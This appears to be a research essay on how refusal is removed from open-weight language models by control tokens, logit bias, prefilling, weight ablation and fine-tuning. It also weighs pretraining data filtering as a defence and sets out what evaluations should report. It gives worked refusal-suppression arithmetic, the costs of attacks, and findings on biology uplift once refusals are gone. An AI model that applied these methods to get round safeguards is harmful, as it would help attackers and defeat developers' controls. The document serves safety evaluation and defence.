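Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

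One study treated lost refusal and added ability separately. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance brought refusal close to zero while largely preserving general ability. Further versions were then trained to be better at hacking, and at biology with access to a web browser.

Biology scores rose considerably, mostly because the model no longer refused and could search the web. The released model had scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused them all, and the trained version scored higher than human experts. Refusals had done little to lower scores on tests of finding errors in laboratory procedures, and the model stayed below the experts on those tests even after training aimed at that skill.

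The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so anti-refusal training had no hidden ability to expose. Training on 264 hacking puzzles improved its score on the hardest set by less than the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before release whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to a "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices significant help in creating known threats. The company's internal advisory group concluded that even OpenAI's own best training methods did not achieve this. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model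 already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests.

The second answer depended on the rivals available at the time, which were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated the rivals' worst case and overestimated how much gpt-oss added to it. They also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level through small steps. If each new model scored two points more than the best existing one, ten releases would add 20 points.

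The baseline for the relative test has already changed. In July 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a full simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The network had no active defenders and was not one of OpenAI's, so the result is not directly comparable with the earlier 0%. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its evaluation of the model as preliminary. Still, a new model that only matched Kimi K3 would pass the relative test, even though it could sometimes attack a small, weakly defended network by itself.

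### Leaving the knowledge out

If removing refusal exposes what a model learned in pretraining, a developer can try to keep dangerous material out of the pretraining text. OpenAI did this to a limited extent with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous text and cutting several biology-related datasets by about half. With refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose datasets had not been cut. The remaining text seems to have given gpt-oss plenty to learn from.

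O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more strictly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training. For the final stage, a weaker version sent such documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless, which cut removals in that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

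The team measured what the models knew with WMDP's biology questions. Always picking the longest answer would get 46% of them right, so the team kept only 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and the team observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

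Fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of biology text, over about 10,000 steps, restored much less knowledge in the filtered models than in models with circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, much as harmless data had weakened TAR and RepNoise, but it couldn't teach the filtered models facts about biological threats that they had never learned.

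Removing an ability from a finished model is much less reliable. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl code. Edits to all the model's layers tended to damage its other coding skills. Edits to a single layer did less damage, but training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance in all five models. They also trained models to refuse 159 geography questions, and the models still picked the right answer about 91% of the time when it was on a list of candidates. The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the small model that drew up the lists was usually right itself.

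### How much 10,000 steps is worth

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had the data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 training steps could easily run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and contain only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material. It is still unknown how good an attacker's data would need to be. If good data is the main obstacle, filtering protects a model mainly from people who lack expertise, and much less from a group that already has specialists.

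The type of data also helps to explain why Rosati and colleagues, who trained on the test questions themselves, found so little difference between filtered and unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers and tested with separate questions. A model can memorize a few answers without learning the field, but an attacker who wants help with an unfamiliar problem needs a model that has learned the field.

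Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A model connected to a search engine can find such text itself, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could also search directly, which limits how much the model adds.

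Teaching the filtered models false facts in place of the missing ones did not help. When the team added altered biology papers to the last stage of training, the models' scores often rose, perhaps because the models still learned from the papers how such questions tend to work.

### Larger and smaller models

Studies published in 2026 tested whether filtering works better as models grow, although none of their models was as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge because such small models barely acquire the latter. Their best method hid individual medical words and phrases instead of dropping whole documents. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed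 only 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as a model filtered this way. It needed about 1/30 of the compute to match a model filtered by dropping whole documents. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger filtered models also regained less through fine-tuning. But every model was fine-tuned on the same half a million tokens per subject, which was a smaller share of the larger models' original training data, so some of that resistance comes from the design of the test. The team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes and has not checked whether the trend continues in frontier models.

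GRAM, the researchers' own method, steers each sensitive subject into a separate part of the network, which a developer can delete before release. It did about as well as filtering the training data when the researchers had labelled all of it. When they labelled only half, filtering let much of the restricted material through. The filtered model predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through training, while the GRAM model did only as well as one 60% of the way through. Real filters will miss some documents, so GRAM's better performance with incomplete labels is a practical advantage.

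Undoing filtering also costs more for larger models, but the cost starts very low. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, leaving out proteins from viruses. Filtering hurt the larger models more, and at 3 billion parameters most of the loss came from one family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to predict viral proteins for $47–79, and cost far less for smaller models.

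It is unclear whether undoing the filtering takes a larger share of the original training as models get bigger. The share rose with size in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models but fell in Rathi and Radford's models. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

Besides leaving material out of the training text, a developer can actively make a model worse at predicting it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on filtered text and regularly interrupted this with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring it up to an unfiltered model's level as after filtering alone. Since undoing filtering alone takes little training in a model this small, a 20-fold increase may still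 be practical for an attacker.

### Where filtering can't replace refusal

Filtering seems to suit precise technical knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. It has worked poorly against general willingness to cause harm. SafeLM became easier to attack when its developers trained it on safe text alone. O'Brien and colleagues tested several SafeLM models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works poorly here because a model needs no special facts to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request.

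A filtered model still needs refusal training for requests that supply the information it lacks. Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it barely knows. When trained to refuse medical questions, models that had never seen medical words did so twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Someone with the weights could presumably remove these refusals like any others, but the model would still know little about medicine.

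Harms that take only ordinary skill have no such second barrier. A threatening letter or a fraudulent email requires only the ability to write, which no developer would filter out. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons. A knife attack takes hardly any technical knowledge, so filtering could do little to make up for the missing refusals.

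Hacking is a harder case because it takes expertise that overlaps with ordinary programming. Every developer is trying to fix the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss in OpenAI's hacking tests. A training-data filter strict enough to keep a model from learning to hack would probably also make it much worse at programming.

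## How a user's access decides whether the three routes are equivalent

Control tokens, weight edits and fine-tuning can all make a model answer requests it used to refuse. The kind of access a user has determines which of the three they can try. A provider that runs the decoder can also block or cancel some of the changes its users make.

### Which routes each arrangement opens

| Arrangement | Token control | Weight editing | Fine-tuning | Who controls the decoder |
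|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only service | No | No | No | The provider |
| Service with prefilling or logit bias | In part | No | No | The provider, apart from the settings it offers |
| Fine-tuning service | Only if the provider offers it too | No | Yes | The provider |
| Release with some parts locked | Usually | Depends on the lock | Depends on the lock | Usually the user |
| Full download | Yes | Yes | Yes | The user |

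Users of a text-only service can still repeat a request or ask for a format that leaves little room for a refusal. Malicious users may also use open-weight models to find weaknesses in the similar closed model behind such a service, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns.

Some providers give customers limited control over tokens without giving them the weights. On certain models, OpenAI lets customers give any token a logit bias between −100 and 100. Anthropic used to recommend prefilling in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, doesn't support it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also return an error if a customer changes the sampling settings, and Claude Fable 5.1 keeps its thinking mode on at all times. Whatever its reasons, a provider can impose such limits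 on every customer by changing its own server, while the developer of a downloaded model can't remove prefilling from other people's software.

A fine-tuning service can do the opposite, letting customers change the weights but not choose the first tokens of a reply. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the AI company's fine-tuning service, Tinker. Customers bring their own data, loss functions and training loops, while the company keeps the weights, monitors use and can withdraw access. Thinking Machines considers this riskier than a service that only runs a model, but less risky than publishing the weights. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, because the provider can still filter the answers even if a customer trains the refusals away, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

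The provider can also screen the training data, but Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem. They add that a developer who offers fine-tuning as a trial run for an open release has a reason not to screen, because the trial is meant to reveal how people would misuse the weights.

When a developer locks parts of a release, users have much of the model but depend on the developer for the rest. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, which keeps some layers on the developer's server, so the server and the user's machine must exchange data for every new token. Hardware locking makes a model run only on approved chips. A developer could also publish encrypted weights that work only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has thousands of times as many.

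With split deployment, control of the decoder depends on which side computes the logits. If the user's machine computes them, the user can bias any token even though some layers are hidden. Those layers may not stay hidden, because attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model. Researchers do not understand well how much harder reconstruction gets as the model or the hidden part grows.

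Another scheme, TaylorMLP, obscures the original weights but still lets users compute the model's exact outputs (*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, 2025). Even if this prevents editing and fine-tuning, anyone who runs the decoder still controls the tokens.

El Feghali and colleagues rearrange models to lock an ability instead. In one instruction-following test of a model with 650 million parameters, the keyed arrangement won more than 85% of comparisons and the public arrangement won about 15%. All three routes remain open to a user who has the public arrangement.

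A user can be able to use all three routes without having a copy of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes an arrangement in which outside auditors can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters. They could test every kind of tampering but could not pass on the tampered model.

### Where the match is exact

A logit bias can have exactly the same effect as a narrow kind of training. Take the earlier invented model that produces its refuse token with probability q = 0.97, refuses at a rate of a = 0.97 after it and refuses at a rate of only b = 0.14 without it. OpenAI adds the bias to the model's logits before sampling. At a temperature of 1, a bias of −7 therefore gives

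q′/(1 − q′) = e⁻⁷ × 0.97/0.03 ≈ 0.029

This makes q′ about 0.03, and the refusal rate falls from 0.945 to

R′ = 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.97 × 0.14 ≈ 0.16

Suppose instead that someone trains the model, and the only effect is to lower the refuse token's logit by 7 on every request. The softmax function receives the same numbers as it did with the bias, so the probability of every possible reply is also the same. An edit can do this too if the model's final step adds a constant to each token's logit, because it only has to lower the refuse token's constant by 7. Nobody could tell the three versions apart by reading their replies.

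The match holds at every temperature as long as the software adds the bias before it divides by the temperature. The refusal rate still depends on the decoder. If the decoder always picks the more likely of the two tokens, it picks the refuse token only when q was above 0.999 before the bias was added. The bias then works like Jain and colleagues' threshold set at 0.999. In the example model, q never reaches 0.999, so the refusal rate is 0.14 instead of 0.16.

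A provider can use the same equivalence to undo the change. If a customer's training did nothing except lower the refuse token's logit by 7, the provider can restore the original behaviour exactly by adding a bias of +7. The provider can't do this for a downloaded model, because only the user who wanted to remove the refusals could add the bias.

A bias on the ordinary words that open a refusal only approximately matches the effect of training. A refuse token appears only at the start of a reply, so a bias on it has no other effect. A bias on "I" affects every later sentence that might use the word, whereas training can change the opening alone. OpenAI also warns that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits into tokens, and that a bias on part of a word can affect other words that contain it.

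Directional ablation of any one matrix can also be written as a low-rank adapter. Ablation replaces a matrix W with W − r(rᵀW), and an adapter replaces it with W + BA, so the two are identical when k = 1, B = −r and A = rᵀW. Fine-tuning can therefore produce this edit in principle, although training may well produce a different change that removes refusal just as effectively. A customer who can only send training data to a service cannot set B and A directly.

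### Where the match breaks down

Fine-tuning on harmful answers usually changes more than one logit. It makes every token of those answers more likely, so it can lower b as well as q. The table also includes the second invented model, which has the same q and a as the first, but its b is 0.90 because most of its refusal doesn't depend on the token. The last row shows the result if training also lowers b to 0.05 in both models.

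| Change | Refusal rate, first model | Refusal rate, second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| Logit bias of −7 | 16% | 90% |
| Training that only lowers the logit by 7 | 16% | 90% |
| Training that also lowers b to 0.05 | 8% | 8% |

A stronger bias can't close the gap because token control only selects behaviour already in the weights, so it can't reduce refusal below b. The magic-token models of Si and colleagues have a harmful mode to select only because the team trained it into them.

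Weight edits can remove refusals that no token controls, but directional ablation adds no knowledge. Fine-tuning can remove those refusals and add knowledge if the attacker has suitable data. It can also reproduce the effect of a token that the user isn't allowed to set, by training the model to generate the respond token at the start of its output. Prefilling can match fine-tuning only where the unmodified model would continue the prefilled text in the way the user wants.

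The routes also differ in whether the change persists. A bias, a prefilled opening or an ablation of activations lasts only as long as the software applies it. Edited or retrained weights keep the change, and whoever made them can publish them as a new model.

### What each route costs

| | Token control | Weight editing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No more than running the model | Arditi and colleagues estimate under $5 for 70 billion parameters | From under $0.20 for ten examples to tens of dollars for thousands of steps |
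| Skill | Changing a template or a setting | Using editing tools, with corrections for some designs | Using training software |
| Data | None | Harmful and harmless requests, without answers | Usually requests with harmful answers |
| Persistence | Only while the software applies it | Permanent in the saved weights | Permanent in the saved weights or adapter |
| Loss of ability | None in the weights | Usually small | Varies, and can be large |
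| Redistribution | A short instruction that works on any unmodified copy | A new set of weights | A small adapter or a new set of weights |

The entries on cost come from different models and years, so they give only the order of magnitude. They also leave out the hardware. Running the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and training them takes more, so token control has an advantage that the table doesn't show.

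Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort the people who might misuse a model into four groups by skill and resources. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI produced the framework together. Ordinary users leave the weights unchanged and rely on tricks and tools that others have published. Skilled developers have a single server and use public tools to train adapters or edit models. Professional teams can do full fine-tuning, and well-resourced actors have data, money and computing comparable to those of the model's developer.

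On this scheme, an ordinary user could follow instructions for a control token but would not edit or train a model. Tse and colleagues point out, however, that the groups interact. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Running a model that someone else has edited or fine-tuned takes no more skill than running the original.

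### How well tampering tests predict other attacks

If fine-tuning can in principle reproduce what the other routes do, a fine-tuning test might give a cautious estimate for all of them. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested how well such an estimate works for attacks that use only a prompt. They used eight methods to suppress Llama 3 8B's knowledge of hazardous biology, and kept eight versions of the model from each. They attacked these and one published model, 65 in total, with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning, removing some of the weights and disturbing the activations.

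The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and for the best version from each of four of the methods. Guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
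| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering brought back most of the knowledge that representation rerouting appeared to have removed in prompt-only tests. TAR resisted tampering much better, but the model's text was often not fluent. Sixteen or fewer fine-tuning steps recovered over 30 percentage points with every method that had kept the model useful.

Che and colleagues ran two hostile fine-tuning attacks, one with adapters and one on all the weights. The better of the two matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed its own prompt attack, which it kept secret from the team members who had built the defences. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

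Fine-tuning could in theory teach a model to answer without any special prompt, so the exceptions suggest that these particular fine-tuning attacks were too weak, rather than that prompts can do something training can't. The comparison may also favour tampering, because each adversarial prompt had to work on any question, and prompts written for individual questions might have done better.

Models weakened more by milder tampering, such as harmless fine-tuning or the removal of some weights, also tended to be weaker against adversarial prompts. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks at a time to predict how each model would do against the most effective prompt attack. Predictions correlated with results at 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and at 0.83 when tampering attacks could be included. The gain is modest, and the models tested were 65 versions of one small model,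 which are far from 65 independent tests.

The evidence on refusal is more limited, because the team attacked only nine published versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to succeed more often than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation between their success rates. Tampering results correlated well with the results of a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation, but this correlation also rests on only those nine models.

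None of the eleven attacks used a control token, prefilling or a logit bias. Fine-tuning results are therefore a reasonable cautious estimate of what prompts can do, but nobody has shown that the same holds for token control. A defence could slow down fine-tuning and still leave refusal dependent on one token. A tester who stopped after a few hundred training steps would then rate the model as much safer than it is for users who can suppress that token.

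### Does a token add risk once the weights are public?

A gating token that makes a model comply may add nothing for a capable attacker, who could fine-tune the model to get the same result. Thinking Machines assumed that refusal would not last when it assessed its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found that they gave no new help with weapons or hacking compared with existing open models. A gating token would not have changed that assessment, because the company was already testing versions that complied.

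That argument is right about the most capable attacker, but it leaves out how many people can carry out an attack. In an invented example, 1,000 people want harmful help and can run a model. Fifty of them could edit or train it, and 900, including those 50, could follow instructions for changing a template. A gating token would let 900 people remove refusal instead of 50. If one of the 50 publishes a copy with refusal removed, the 900 can download it, so the token no longer gives more people access to a model without refusal.

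A token therefore adds most between a model's release and the first good stripped copy. This period could be short for a popular model, but longer for a very large one, since Tse and colleagues expect few people to have the computing power and expertise to fine-tune such models. A token could also remain useful to customers of a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model and allows prefilling, because they cannot load modified weights there. A platform can take down a stripped copy if it finds one, although Casper and colleagues say platforms struggle to do this. An instruction that fits in one sentence, however, is practically impossible to withdraw.

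The opposing argument, that token control matters because it makes misuse cheaper and easier, is stronger on skill than on money. The alternatives already cost only a few dollars, so the saving in money is small. The saving in skill is larger, but prefilling takes about as little skill as using a dedicated token. FAR.AI's *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that none of the open-weight models it tested was fully robust to prefilling. A gating token adds little to a model that already complies when its response is prefilled. It would add more to a model that has learned to return to refusing after a harmful opening, because users could easily bypass that training with the token.

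How much the easier route matters also depends on who uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated people as the greater concern. A control token doesn't give anyone an incentive, and motivated people can learn to fine-tune or find a copy with its safeguards already removed. The token mainly helps people who want harmful answers but wouldn't make much effort to get them.

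Developers can't see how people use downloaded copies, so counting is unlikely to settle the matter. On the available evidence, a gating token hardly changes the worst case for a fully downloadable model. But it can let more people reach that worst case, at least for a while, and a developer who trains such a token into a model takes on that risk unnecessarily.

### What an evaluation has to state

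Standard access labels are too vague to show which routes a tester tried. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* puts fine-tuning under white-box access. Testers who report a "grey-box" test may therefore have fine-tuned the model or only seen its probabilities.

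Levels of access can't all be ranked from weak to strong. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) places access to the weights above access to a model's probabilities, and both above text-only access. That order is sound, because anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities. But fine-tuning and prefilling services don't fit into this ranking. Good results from testers who could only fine-tune are weak evidence about customers who can only prefill, and vice versa.

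An evaluation should instead list what the testers could change and what they did change:

| What to state | Why it can alter the result |
|---|---|
| Template, system prompt and opening tokens | Deleting the system prompt or prefilling a reply can remove much of the refusal |
| Sampling settings, logit bias and number of attempts | In the example above, the same bias gives a refusal rate of 16% or 14%, depending on the decoder |
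| Filters and special decoders in use | Someone with a full download can leave them out |
| Changes to activations or weights, and how complete they were | A single-layer edit can miss refusal that a full edit would remove |
| Fine-tuning data, method, settings and number of steps | A defence can resist one kind of training and fail against another |
| Documents or search tools available | A model can use information that it never learned |
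| General ability after each change | A broken model can look either very safe or very unsafe |

Tests of tamper resistance have to cover tokens as well as weights. Tse and colleagues want worst-case tests to include fine-tuning, steering, model editing, pruning, merging and several other interventions, but they don't mention prefilling or control tokens. TamperBench has a similar gap, since all nine of its attacks change weights or internal representations. A perfect fine-tuning test would make up for this gap, but real tests have limited budgets, and the ICML study of SafeLM broke the model's safeguards without changing any weights. Checking a prefilled opening or a suppressed token takes almost no effort compared with fine-tuning.

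Testers also need to test models with the same access that users will have. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026, first to selected security partners, then more widely through a hosted service, and finally as downloadable weights. A refusal rate accurate for the hosted service would not have described the downloadable model. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the form of release changes. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one, because its developer can't add restrictions after release.

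Even a complete list doesn't guarantee that the testers found the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests of open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning, but says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. A report on the second invented model could still avoid the most misleading claim, a single refusal rate of 97%, by giving 97% for people who can only send text, 90% for people who can suppress the refuse token, and at most 8% for people who can fine-tune. The last figure is an upper limit because a better attack might lower it.
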